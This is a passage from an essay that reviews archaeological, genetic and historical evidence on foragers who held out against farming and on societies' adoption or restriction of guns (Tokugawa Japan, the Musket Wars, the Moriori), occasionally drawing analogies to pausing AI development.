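The Danish figure of 735 years is probably too short. It is presumably an average over only the runs in which the foragers disappeared, and in more than half of the accepted runs, Denmark still had a noticeable forager population when the study window ended. The median time to disappearance across all the accepted runs must therefore fall after the end of the window. The dates are compatible with foragers lasting a very long time alongside Danish farmers, though they don't prove that any did.

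These samples are also small. For comparison, *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe* draws on 1,960 dates from 608 sites in the central and western Baltic. It also offers a rival explanation, climate change. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues held climate constant, so their good fit shows that contact between the two groups could have produced the curves, but it does not rule out a role for climate.

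A more serious limit is that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues fitted only cases in which farmers survive in the long run. They did this to save computing time, which is reasonable for three places where we know farming won. But it means the timings show only how long replacement took where it happened, not how often farmers win. The researchers leave open the possibility that earlier attempts to farm in eastern Iberia failed, and they think archaeologists would probably not have found the remains.

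### Whose descendants had the land

Geneticists need DNA from skeletons to tell whether the farmers of 3500 BCE were newcomers or descendants of local foragers who had taken up farming, because radiocarbon dates cannot show this. They choose reference groups, such as early Anatolian farmers and western European foragers, and work out which mixture of them best matches each later person's genome. Ancestry turnover is the share of a region's ancestry that newcomers replaced. If local forager ancestry fell from 100 percent before farming arrived to 20 percent afterwards, the turnover is 80 percent.

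Between 6500 and 4000 BCE, incoming farmers usually replaced 70 to 100 percent of local ancestry in Europe, according to Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, is about an exception in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse. The usual pattern is very hard to reconcile with the once-popular idea that farming spread mainly because foragers copied their neighbours, since most of the people farming in Europe in 4000 BCE were descended mainly from people who had farmed elsewhere.

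*Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) added 317 ancient genomes to more than 1,300 already published. Farmer ancestry took nearly 3,000 years to cross the continent, appearing in the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and in Denmark about 5,900 years ago. In many western regions farmers replaced foragers almost entirely, and in Britain the replacement seems to have been complete. Later farmers rarely had more than about 10 percent ancestry from local foragers, although among early farmers in Portugal the share was between 27 and 43 percent.

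East of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, foragers kept their ancestry, and mostly their way of life, until about 5,000 years ago. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow in Stone Age Central and Eastern Europe* found 4,000 years of genetic continuity around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine. How long foragers lasted in Europe therefore depended greatly on where they lived.

Denmark is the best-documented case of delay followed by rapid change. The farming frontier stopped south of Denmark around 5200 BCE and stayed there for more than a thousand years. After about 4000 BCE, farming spread as far as central Sweden, and Denmark's ancestry changed abruptly. Denmark's own foragers contributed only a little ancestry, and only to some individuals. Danish farmers had up to about 25 percent forager ancestry, among the highest shares in farming Europe, but Allentoft and colleagues traced most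 of it to foragers from elsewhere in western Europe. The incoming farmers' ancestors had evidently mixed with those foragers before reaching Denmark.

The genetic evidence suggests a faster change than the radiocarbon model does. Small groups of foragers could explain part of the difference if they survived for centuries, leaving camps for archaeologists to date but contributing hardly any genes to later Danes. Shell middens may also be overrepresented among the Danish dates. Where the two kinds of evidence conflict, the DNA is probably the better guide to who took over Denmark, and the dates to how long some people kept foraging.

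About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea in turn replaced most of Denmark's farmers, even though the farmers had the technology that their forager predecessors lacked. Plague or war may have weakened the farmers first. A large population turnover is therefore not enough to show that the people who were replaced lacked a decisive technology.

### Mixing came later

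The share of forager ancestry is a poor guide to how often foragers and farmers had children together, because mixing adds up as farmers advance. In earlier simulations, a mixing rate of only 5 percent at each stage could leave the farmers at the far end with half their ancestry from foragers. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, tried to estimate the rate. They simulated farmers spreading across a map divided into squares 100 kilometres wide, each with room for a forager population and a farmer population, and compared the results with 67 ancient genomes from sites between northwestern Anatolia and central Europe. About 96 percent of the simulations failed before the genetic comparison because they had no people living at a place and time from which archaeologists have found human remains.

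Of the six scenarios compared, the most probable, at 77 percent, had mixing increase over time within each square. Farmers and foragers hardly mixed when farmers first arrived, but the rate later rose to about 5 percent. The rise lasted an estimated 1,750 years, but the 95 percent interval runs from 50 to 3,400 years, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its length. The results do not show whether mixing was more common in some parts of the route than in others.

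Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the first farmers settled on land that suited crops, perhaps away from the foragers, and that the two groups interacted more once farming was well established. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports other evidence consistent with long coexistence. It found that the two groups mixed repeatedly over three millennia, and that some foragers had no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BCE.

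The same simulations give the farmers an effective population about five times the foragers', with a likely range of three to seven times. Effective population is a measure of breeding numbers that geneticists infer from genetic variety, and it is usually smaller than a headcount. The five-to-one ratio is far below the forty to one that Bowles and Choi's figures for wheat would allow. The two groups also seem to have competed for only about a fifth of their resources.

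Even such mild competition may have been enough to drive foragers out. If each farmer uses a fifth as much of what foragers live on as another forager would, then five farmers for every forager the land could support would leave no room for foragers. By this rough arithmetic, farmers could replace foragers slowly, and without much open rivalry, because farmers were so numerous.

### What turnover means for the people who lost

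Ancestry turnover of 90 percent can happen without a massacre. Suppose 1,000 foragers join 9,000 farmers and marry freely. After enough generations, nobody forages, everyone has about 10 percent forager ancestry, and a geneticist finds 90 percent turnover. If the farmers had instead killed 800 of the foragers and the other 200 had married in, the turnover would be about 98 percent, only eight percentage points higher even though most of the foragers were killed.

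The assimilation is visible in at least one Danish grave. A man buried at Dragsholm between about 5,950 and 5,660 years ago had the ancestry of the local foragers, but he ate a farmer's diet and was buried with a farmer's grave goods. He, or perhaps his parents, had joined the farmers, which neither the grave goods nor the genome would have shown alone.

Kyushu is an example on a larger scale. Its foragers disappear in every accepted run, yet Crema and Shoda note that migrants and locals mixed, and that researchers recognise this mixing as the origin of the modern Japanese population. So the foragers of Japan have many living descendants, although their society was absorbed. Foragers who mainly wanted descendants might not have minded this outcome, but it would be a complete failure for anyone who wanted to preserve a way of life or self-rule.

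The number of foragers who took this route is uncertain. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues represent it with a parameter, the share *a*, but they cap it at 30 percent, and the estimates range widely even within that limit. The parameter also covers everything from marriage to foragers working out how to farm on their own.

### Did anyone refuse?

None of these methods can show whether a people refused to farm or were unable to. Farming may have started late just because the soil was bad. Rice took a long time to reach southern Kyushu, for instance, most likely because the land there was less suitable for irrigated fields.

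The Danish foragers look most like a society that refused farming, but nobody knows why farming came late to Denmark. They dealt with farmers for centuries, especially after about 4400 BCE, so they must have known about farming, and their rich coastal fishing gave them a good reason not to take it up. But the climate may have been wrong for the crops of the time. Or the foragers may have been numerous and warlike enough to keep farmers out, which would not necessarily mean that they rejected farming itself.

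If the foragers did refuse farming, they kept their land and their way of life for more than a thousand years beside people who farmed, then lost both within a few centuries. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues accepted radiocarbon dates with a standard error of up to 120 years, and Tsoupas and colleagues counted time in generations of 25 years, so neither study would have detected a band of foragers that gave up farming for ten years and then resumed it.

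## Foragers who held out, and farmers who stopped farming

Farmers replaced foragers across most of Europe, but some foragers lasted thousands of years longer than others, and a few societies that had farmed for centuries cut back or stopped. The competitive ratchet does not easily explain these cases. They are also the closest archaeology comes to showing deliberate refusal, because several of these peoples knew how to farm.

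### The wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse

The best-documented holdouts lived in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, in what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Olalde and colleagues analysed DNA from 112 people who lived in the region between 8500 and 1700 BCE. Farmers from central Europe reached its southern edge around 5500 BCE and settled on loess, a fertile windblown soil. People to the north lived on dunes and river banks among peat bogs and river deltas. They took up some farming but continued to get most of their food by hunting, fishing and gathering until the third millennium BCE.

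Ancestry varied widely in the wetlands during the first farming period (4400 to 3800 BCE). A mother and daughter from one Dutch site descended entirely from foragers, while others had 37 to 84 percent forager ancestry. The share then settled at about 40 to 50 percent for some 1,500 years. Populations with that much forager ancestry disappeared from most of Europe about 3,000 years before they disappeared from the wetlands.

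The farmer ancestry came mainly through women. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to all their children, so geneticists can trace male and female lines separately. All 43 men from this period, excluding close relatives, had Y chromosome types common among earlier foragers. But 50 of the 71 mitochondrial lineages probably came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues think that forager communities took in women from farming groups, who probably brought knowledge of farming with them.

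Even a modest number of marriages could have had this effect. Suppose one mother in ten in every generation came from a farming village and everyone else was local, so that each generation got 5 percent of its ancestry from the new arrivals. After about 14 generations, or 350 years, half of the community's ancestry and roughly three quarters of its maternal lines would come from farmers, but every paternal line would still be local. The real figures are close to these. The intake must have slowed later, or the later brides must have come from communities that were already mixed, because otherwise the forager share would have kept falling. A society can therefore show a genetic turnover of about 50 percent without having been conquered or displaced.

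Olalde and colleagues suggest that the wetlands stayed different for so long because the ground did not suit the farming that the first farmers brought from central Europe, while the rivers and marshes were rich in wild food. Isolation does not explain the difference. Three people who lived at a site near modern Tiel around 3700 BCE had only about 20 percent forager ancestry, and the pottery there resembles that of farmers to the southeast. They were probably newcomers, so farmers could enter the region, but did not take it over.

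The wetlanders took up as much farming as was useful to them, so they were not strictly refusers. Around 3000 BCE, when the ard (a simple plough) reached the region, they moved to an economy based mainly on farming. The Corded Ware culture, which people with steppe ancestry were spreading across much of Europe, arrived soon afterwards. The wetlanders adopted its pottery but took in hardly any of its people. Of three individuals from settlements with Corded Ware pots, one had no steppe ancestry, and the other two got only 12 to 16 percent of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups.

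The wetlanders' long continuity ended when the Bell Beaker culture, named for its bell-shaped pots, appeared in the region around 2500 BCE. The 13 Bell Beaker users whose DNA Olalde and colleagues examined had only 13 to 18 percent local ancestry, and this time the newcomers included men as well as women. Several centuries may separate these 13 people from the three Corded Ware users, so the change could have taken one generation or ten. The wetlanders lost their majority in the region about five hundred years after they had begun to farm in earnest, so a refusal to farm is unlikely to have caused the loss.

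### The seal hunters of the Baltic

In the Baltic, foragers took over land that farmers had left. Farmers of the Funnel Beaker culture reached east-central Sweden around 4000 BCE, but by about 3300 BCE their numbers had fallen, possibly because summers had cooled, and they withdrew southward. People of the Pitted Ware culture then replaced them, according to *Maritime Hunter-Gatherers Adopt Cultivation at the Farming Extreme of Northern Europe* (Vanhanen, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2019). The Pitted Ware people lived on seals, fish and sea birds, and spread along the coasts as far as Denmark and southern Norway. Their way of life lasted almost unchanged for nearly a millennium, until about 2300 BCE.

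They also had grain. Vanhanen and colleagues report 30 cereal grains from 11 sites in the northern Baltic region that date to these centuries. Some come from the Åland Islands, which lay across about 70 kilometres of open sea. Archaeologists have found no trace of Funnel Beaker farmers there, and the nearest known farming settlement of the time was about 370 kilometres away. The seal hunters therefore probably grew their own barley on the islands, though nobody has found the threshing waste that would confirm it. Chemical traces show that they still lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering. Vanhanen and colleagues suggest that they kept the grain for ritual feasts, perhaps eating it with pork.

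This is about as close as archaeology can come to showing that people deliberately rejected farming. People who could carry seed across open sea and raise a crop on a small rocky island understood farming well enough. They apparently decided that hunting seals was a better living, and kept to that decision for about forty generations.

On Gotland, an island off Sweden's east coast, Pitted Ware foragers lived alongside Funnel Beaker farmers for more than 500 years, between about 3300 and 2800 BCE. In *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers*, Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues (2026) compared six of the farmers with 19 of the foragers. The foragers had roughly 30 percent farmer-related ancestry, although the exact share is uncertain because both groups were already mixed. Most of the foragers' mixing with farmers had happened before Pitted Ware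 people reached the island. Five of the foragers showed signs of more recent mixing, which could have happened on Gotland. But Fraser and colleagues found no forager who was related to any of the farmers, using a method that can detect relatives as distant as third cousins.

The farmers on Gotland disappeared first, leaving only the Pitted Ware people after about 2700 BCE, the opposite of what the ratchet would lead us to expect. Disease might explain it, but Fraser and colleagues found evidence of plague bacteria in both groups, so the foragers had no obvious protection. There is also little sign that the foragers drove the farmers out. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports skull injuries in 12 of 116 adults from Pitted Ware graves on the island, and only one of the injuries was fatal. Nobody knows who inflicted them, and arrows and spears can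 kill without marking bone. Still, archaeologists have found no evidence of mass violence in southern Scandinavia in this period.

Herders of the Battle Axe culture, a Scandinavian branch of Corded Ware, then reached Sweden around 2800 BCE. They probably mixed with resident farmers but not much with foragers, according to *The genomic ancestry of the Scandinavian Battle Axe Culture people*. On Gotland, some Pitted Ware graves contain battle axes, or bodies in the crouched position that the herders used for their own dead. Coutinho, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Neolithic Pitted Ware culture foragers were culturally but not genetically influenced*, analysed the genomes of 25 people from the island's Pitted Ware cemeteries to see whether the people in such graves were immigrants. Eleven of the burials had Battle Axe features, twelve were typical Pitted Ware burials, and two were unclear.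 All 25 people belonged to the same population, and Coutinho and colleagues found no gene flow from the herders, so the seal hunters had adopted some of their neighbours' burial customs without intermarrying with them.

A single new culture replaced both the Pitted Ware and Battle Axe cultures around 2300 BCE. It is unclear what happened to the seal hunters themselves. Later Pitted Ware sites on Gotland contain grindstones and the bones of domestic animals, so some of the islanders may have been taking up farming. The earliest person with steppe ancestry yet found on the island lived sometime between 2030 and 1890 BCE. Newcomers had arrived by then, but the foragers could have joined them, moved away or died out before they came.

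Farther north, foraging may have lasted almost to modern times. *The most recent baltic sea marine hunter-gatherers?* (Lahtinen, Hakamäki and Kuusela, 2022) examines the teeth of a person from a cemetery in northern Finland who had depended on seals for years, possibly as late as the fifteenth or sixteenth century CE. Because the evidence comes from one person, we can't tell from it how many others lived this way.

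### Farmers who gave up grain

Farmers brought cereals to Britain around 4000 BCE. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) argued that these farmers' descendants largely stopped growing cereals between about 3300 and 1500 BCE and lived mainly from their herds. They based this on more than 700 radiocarbon dates from individual crop remains and wild food plants. The cereal dates nearly stop after about 3350 BCE, while dates from hazelnut shells continue.

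The population was also shrinking, which by itself would leave fewer grains to find. Stevens and Fuller later estimated, in *Alternative strategies to agriculture* (2015), that by about 2350 BCE mainland Britain had roughly a quarter of its earlier population. The number of dates from wild plants had fallen to 30 percent of its earlier level, and the number from cereals to about 13 percent. If people had kept eating the same things, both would have fallen by the same proportion.

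Stevens and Fuller blame the weather, which became colder and wetter in the centuries after 3600 BCE. Such conditions are especially bad for wheat. In the Scottish islands, people responded by growing more barley, a hardier crop, and storing it. On the mainland, they moved around more and relied on a wider range of foods, including hazelnuts. Even the island farmers declined after about 2850 BCE, when temperatures fell again.

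Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, objected that the importance of crops probably varied from place to place and that one model should not cover all of the British Isles. Bishop listed Scottish sites with cereals from the period when farming had supposedly lapsed. Stevens and Fuller replied that only four of 13 such sites on the Scottish mainland had clearly produced more than ten grains. Worms and roots also carry grain down into older layers of soil. In Stevens and Fuller's own data, 19 percent of the dated crop remains turned out to be from about 500 BCE or later. However, they acknowledged that two barley dates from a site in southeastern Scotland hint at some farming between 3000 and 2500 BCE. The dispute was still open in 2022, when *Scotland’s first farmers* noted evidence that cultivation had remained important in Scotland.

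Most people on the British mainland probably grew much less grain for several centuries, though some in Scotland may have kept growing it throughout. Those who cut back still had livestock, so they had not returned to the life of their forager predecessors. They also built Stonehenge in this period. Britain is a poor test of whether a society can give up a technology that its rivals keep, because the sea separated these people from most of the farmers who might have wanted their land.

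A clearer case of foragers succeeding farmers comes from the Great Basin, the dry country between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada. People archaeologists call the Fremont grew maize in what is now Utah for about a thousand years, while also hunting and gathering a good deal. Maize farming had largely ended there by about 1300 CE. When Europeans arrived, the land belonged to Numic-speaking peoples such as the Ute, Paiute and Shoshone, who lived mostly by foraging.

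Archaeologists disagree about how much these foragers had to do with the end of farming. Drought may have ruined the maize before they came, and some of the Fremont may have moved away or become foragers themselves. But the newcomers may also have been better at living there. Robert Bettinger, who later helped develop the ratchet theory, and Martin Baumhoff argued in 1982 that Numic peoples put more work into harvesting small seeds than earlier foragers had, and so could live more densely on the same land. If Numic peoples also got more from the land than farmers whose maize kept failing, the ratchet would have favoured them. They kept most of the region for roughly five centuries, until American settlers began to arrive in the 1840s.

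### What happened to Britain's first farmers

Bell Beaker users reached Britain around 2450 BCE, and within a few centuries their ancestry had replaced 90 to 100 percent of the local ancestry. Olalde and colleagues traced most of them to the lower Rhine and Meuse, so one of the largest population replacements in European prehistory came from the region where foragers had long held out against farming.

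The British stopped growing grain, their numbers fell, and people from the continent took the island. The ratchet theory predicts such a penalty for giving up a productive technology, but farmers who had kept their crops did little better. In the lower Rhine and Meuse, where people had taken up the plough, Bell Beaker users replaced 82 to 87 percent of the earlier ancestry. Denmark's farmers also lost most of their land to people with steppe ancestry.

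The newcomers do not seem to have won by growing more grain, either. *Long-term hunter-gatherer continuity in the Rhine-Meuse region was disrupted by local formation*, an earlier version of the DNA study by Olalde, Altena and colleagues, notes that the newcomers farmed much as the people they replaced had. Cereals reappeared in Britain at about the time the newcomers arrived, but only at a low level. Stevens and Fuller date the return of large-scale cereal farming to about 1500 BCE, nearly a thousand years later.

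Giving up grain could still have mattered indirectly, by leaving fewer people to resist or absorb the newcomers. If 300 migrants settle in a district of 400 people and marry freely with the locals, the migrants contribute 43 percent of the later ancestry. If the district has only 100 people, they contribute 75 percent. But the same bad weather may have reduced both the harvests and the population. If so, more people might have starved if they had kept growing wheat.

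Olalde and colleagues do not know what set off the migration. In the earlier version, they say a farming crisis, epidemics and violence between groups could have helped the newcomers. It would be useful to know whether the locals were already disappearing when the newcomers landed, but the British of this period cremated their dead, which destroys DNA.

### What the holdouts had in common

All the long-lasting foragers lived where farming offered little advantage. Early crops did badly in Dutch peat, barley was risky in the northern Baltic, and maize was unreliable in the Great Basin. This seems to have been the most important condition for foraging to last, as the theories of competition predict.

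Plentiful wild food also helped foragers hold out. Seals and fish fed the Pitted Ware people well enough for them to stay in one place for much of the year and make large amounts of pottery. But in Denmark, foraging eventually gave way to farming despite good fishing, perhaps because farmers by then had crops that grew well there.

Most of the holdouts also dealt with their neighbours. Pitted Ware people obtained flint from southern Sweden, and the Rhine-Meuse communities took in wives and adopted pottery styles. People sometimes moved the other way. *Vittrup Man* describes a man found in Denmark whose ancestry closely resembled that of Gotland's seal hunters, although most Danes then were farmers. Still, trade was probably not essential. After the supply of southern flint dwindled in east-central Sweden, the Pitted Ware people there carried on for centuries with little of it.

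They also adopted part of the technology, which makes them imperfect examples of refusal but may be one reason they lasted. A community that already grows a little barley can grow more if the seals stop coming, without having to learn to farm while hungry. A country that stopped developing AI but kept using its existing systems would have a similar advantage, though its rivals would have far more use for AI than early farmers had for Dutch peatland.

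### Survivorship, and how long is long enough

We cannot infer from these cases how often refusal works, because a band that turned down farming and lost its land twenty years later would leave almost nothing for archaeologists to find. The Pitted Ware people left more than 220 known graves, most of them on Gotland, because they lived there for centuries. The same bias affects the list of what the holdouts had in common. To test that list, archaeologists would need to know how many forager groups had land poorly suited to crops, plenty of wild food and friendly neighbours, and disappeared anyway.

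But the successes were real, and they lasted much longer than a human lifetime. The farmers and seal hunters of Gotland were neighbours for about twice as long as the United States has existed. The seal hunters' culture eventually ended, but so did the cultures of Gotland's farmers, the Battle Axe herders and the builders of Stonehenge. If ending eventually counts as failure, hardly any prehistoric society succeeded, with or without farming.

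The slow improvement of farming helped foragers hold out. Farmers reached the edge of the Rhine-Meuse wetlands about 2,500 years before the plough did. During that time, a community that lived mostly by fishing and hunting didn't need to decide quickly how much farming to accept.

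## Guns in Japan, New Zealand and the Chatham Islands: the written record

Historians have edicts, village registers and eyewitness reports on the spread of guns, so they can often tell who decided what, and when. The seal hunters of the Baltic left no such record of why they grew so little barley. Japan never abandoned guns, although people who hope that societies can give up dangerous technologies often cite it as having done so for more than two centuries. Still, its weapons hardly changed for about two hundred years while Europe's improved, so it remains one of the best tests of what a society loses during a long pause.

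### Did Japan give up the gun?

In 1543 Portuguese traders took shelter from a storm at Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. The island's lord bought two of their muskets and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a short history from the Japanese government ministry MLIT. These were matchlocks, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder. Japan was in a long civil war among regional lords, called daimyo, who could not go without the new weapon for long. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reports that one northern clan gathered 250 men, 100 of them with guns, for the invasion of Korea in 1592. At the battle of Sekigahara in 1600 the same clan had about 2,700 men, including 1,200 gunners.

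After winning at Sekigahara, Tokugawa Ieyasu founded the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. The shogunate did not want any daimyo to restart the war. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder, and every order needed approval from Edo (now Tokyo). It paid the gunsmiths whether they made guns or not, because idle smiths might have found secret customers. Sakai, another gunsmithing town, stayed busy for longer. Its smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653, but at most about 500 a year around 1700.

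Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this decline famous in the 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Perrin claimed that Japan put its guns aside after 1637 and used almost none for more than two centuries. He attributed this in large part to the pride of the samurai, hereditary warriors who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a master swordsman. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that the story appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

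Historians of Japan have rejected most of the claim that the country gave up guns. Guns remained common, and in many places villagers owned more of them than warriors did. Enomoto, drawing on Japanese historians' archival work, reports that peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had only 200. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, in the south, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. After the great peasant uprising of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his domain, but his successor returned them in 1639.

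Villagers wanted guns mainly because of boar and deer. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the period people thought of guns as farm tools and did not use them against one another in quarrels. From the 1840s, fear of masterless samurai and other armed drifters led villagers to treat guns as weapons again. One estimate puts the number of guns in the country at 150,000 to 200,000, but Howell points out that it is based on the size of the samurai population, so the true number may have been far higher.

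There is still disagreement about why gunmaking declined. In a review of Perrin, quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the historian Conrad Totman wrote, "Guns went out of style because war ended." The historian Peter Lorge also thinks peace made guns irrelevant. Alexander Astroth partly defends Perrin, arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended the making and improvement of guns. On this view, the shogunate itself hardly needed new guns once the daimyo could not get any.

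The dates support Astroth's account of production. Sakai's output peaked in the middle of the seventeenth century, about forty years after the last big siege of the civil wars, so peace alone had not ended demand. According to Galindo García, the steepest falls came after the shogunate restricted guns around Edo in 1657 and again when it extended such rules to the whole country later in the century. But many of the guns made at the peak were probably for licensed hunters and farmers. If the daimyo had expected another war, they would surely have tried harder to evade the rules.

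Japanese guns almost completely stopped improving. The Japanese knew by 1643 about flintlocks, which strike their own spark and need no burning cord. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but the design never spread. Villagers passed on the same licensed guns for generations, and samurai turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools, secret scrolls and richly decorated weapons. Japan therefore came closer to freezing the technology than giving it up, so the case is more relevant to a pause in AI development that leaves existing systems in use.

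### One government and no near rival

The freeze was in effect an arms agreement among more than two hundred lords, but the strongest of them had imposed it and could enforce it. The lords, or daimyo, had to spend part of their time in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The travel and the second household cost so much that they had little left for rearming. Guards on the roads checked for guns entering the city and women leaving it, since a lord planning to rebel would want to smuggle both.

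Japan also had no neighbour dangerous enough to make the shogunate regret its policy on guns. Japan's invasions of Korea in the 1590s failed, and it fought no other major foreign war until the nineteenth century. The shogunate restricted travel abroad in 1635, expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined Dutch traders to a small island in Nagasaki harbour, so a daimyo could not easily buy foreign guns.

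Enforcement in the villages was much weaker. The shogunate ordered gun licensing around Edo in 1661 and had to repeat the order in 1675. Howell reports that inspectors in the late 1830s found hidden guns in 498 villages of the Edo region. The inspectors mostly registered the guns and let the owners off. A few thousand old matchlocks scattered among farmers could not bring down the government, so the ban could be widely violated and still serve its main purpose. A ban on a technology that is dangerous even in one person's hands would leave much less room for violations.

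Peasants and lords both kept their guns, but Enomoto describes an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesting villagers sometimes brought guns, but fired them as signals. A lord who shot at villagers risked losing their acceptance of his rule and being punished by the shogunate. In 1610 the shogunate also threatened to wipe out any village whose people used bows, spears or guns in a dispute with another village over land or water.

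Samuel Lee and two colleagues offer a more general explanation in *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026), a paper featured on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. They start from the fact that a deadlier weapon makes people more afraid to start a fight but also makes each fight more deadly. Suppose a district has 100 fights a year and one in ten kills somebody, so that ten people die. A new weapon raises the risk to one in five. If fear of it cuts the number of fights to 30, only six people die. If the number falls only to 70, 14 people die. (The figures are invented.)

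Lee and colleagues argue that the result depends largely on how much people have to lose. Prosperous people are easy to deter, and as the killing declines they invest more in their farms and trades, which gives them still more to lose. Poor people are harder to deter, and when the killing gets worse they stop investing because they may not live to benefit. Weapons that let an attacker win before the victim can respond also push a society towards violence. City Journal's *When Do Weapons Make Things Worse?* (2026) summarises how the paper applies this to Japan: guns were common, but the country was growing richer and stayed peaceful until rural conditions worsened and the U.S. Navy arrived.

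City Journal praises the framework but calls it "certainly not hard proof of very much", because it rests on a model and a few debatable histories. Japan is an awkward test in any case, since a strong government punished people who fought. Medieval Iceland, another of the paper's cases, is a better test because it had no ruler, and its armed households kept order for about three centuries. The theory helps explain how people who already have the same weapons can live together, but it is less useful for judging whether a country can safely fall behind a foreign power.

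### The Musket Wars

New Zealand had no central government in 1800, and each Māori tribe lived near tribes it had fought before. Around 1807 the Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, took a few muskets to a battle against the Ngāti Whātua and lost badly. *The Musket Wars*, a documentary by the public broadcaster RNZ, describes how the Ngāti Whātua dropped to the ground as the guns fired, then charged before the Ngāpuhi could reload.

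Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi leader who survived by hiding in a swamp, concluded that his people needed many more muskets. In 1820 he went to England to help a missionary compile a Māori dictionary and met King George IV, who gave him presents. On the way home he traded most of his gifts in Sydney for 300 muskets, as NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* recounts. In 1822 he led about 3,000 warriors against the Waikato tribes at Mātakitaki, a group of forts where some 5,000 people were sheltering. Many of the defenders had never heard gunfire. They panicked, a bridge collapsed under them, and perhaps 1,500 died, many of them crushed or smothered.

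The other tribes hurried to arm themselves. Traders charged up to 200 baskets of potatoes or 25 pigs for one musket. Tribes made captives grow the food, traded it for guns and used the guns to take more captives. Those who could not keep up often fled, and the land around what is now Auckland was mostly empty from 1825 to 1835. Refugees attacked people farther south. Waikato rivals drove the Ngāti Toa leader Te Rauparaha from his home in the early 1820s. He then seized territory around Wellington and later invaded the South Island.

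Waikato recovered quickly from the disaster at Mātakitaki. Six years later, its leader Te Wherowhero launched the first of several successful attacks on the north. According to Keane's *Musket wars*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, Waikato successfully defended its lands against the northern invaders. By the 1830s most tribes had muskets and had learned to build forts with trenches and raised firing positions, so there were no more easy victories. The historian James Belich thinks the wars stopped because everyone now had muskets and potatoes. Christian teaching, exhaustion and European diseases also helped end them.

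The Musket Wars probably killed about 20,000 people, directly or indirectly, out of a Māori population of perhaps 100,000. Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* gives this death toll as likely but notes that the actual number is unknown. Many of the deaths were from new diseases that war parties and refugees carried. RNZ gives an estimate of 50,000 people killed, injured, enslaved or driven from their land.

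Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the musket. Angela Ballara argues that tribes were settling old grievances according to their own customs and would have gone to war anyway, though with less destruction. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* reports Tom Brooking's doubt that the gun was much use in the heat of battle, because it was slow to reload and unreliable beyond about 50 metres. Ballara and Belich give more weight to the potato. Ritual rules required men to grow kūmara, the sweet potato Māori had brought from Polynesia, but women and slaves could grow the new potatoes, which freed men to fight. The potato also yielded more food per hectare, and war parties could carry it on long marches.

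The effects of muskets and potatoes are hard to separate, because tribes traded potatoes for muskets and then used the muskets to capture people who would grow potatoes. As in the competitive ratchet, a better food supply turned into military strength, but here it happened within a decade. The musket's exact contribution is uncertain, but Ngāpuhi dominated the north while they had far more guns than their neighbours and lost that dominance once their neighbours had caught up.

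The wars also fit Lee and colleagues' theory fairly well, although New Zealand is not one of the cases in their abstract. Muskets made violence worse while attackers could surprise people who had none, but they no longer brought easy victories once the targets could shoot back from trenches.

The Māori tribes that suffered most seem to have adopted muskets late rather than refused them. They could catch up because traders sold muskets to anyone with enough pigs, potatoes or flax. A country that resumed AI development after a pause might find it harder to buy the best chips, particularly if its rival or its rival's allies made them.

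### The Moriori

The Moriori live on the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres southeast of mainland New Zealand. They share Polynesian ancestry with the Māori, and their ancestors probably came from New Zealand around 1500. Davis and Solomon (2005), in *Moriori*, relate the tradition that an early chief named Nunuku-whenua ended a war between the islands' tribes by forbidding killing for all time. The rule, which became known as Nunuku's Law, came with a curse on anyone who broke it.

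Davis and Solomon write that the Moriori then lived in peace for 600 years. That cannot be right if settlers first arrived around 1500, but the rule could still have lasted for up to three centuries. Nine tribes had agreed to it, without any outsiders, on islands that were hard to leave and hard to reach.

A British ship reached the Chatham Islands in 1791, and its crew shot a Moriori man dead in a misunderstanding over fishing nets. The elders decided that their people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors. Sealers and whalers followed, bringing diseases and destroying the seals that the Moriori depended on for food and clothing. Māori sailors on some of the ships took news of the islands back to New Zealand.

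In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, came to settle on the Chatham Islands. They were originally from Taranaki, on the North Island, and had moved south during the Musket Wars. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, they sailed in an overcrowded European ship that made two trips, arriving on 17 November and 5 December. Many were weak from the voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health.

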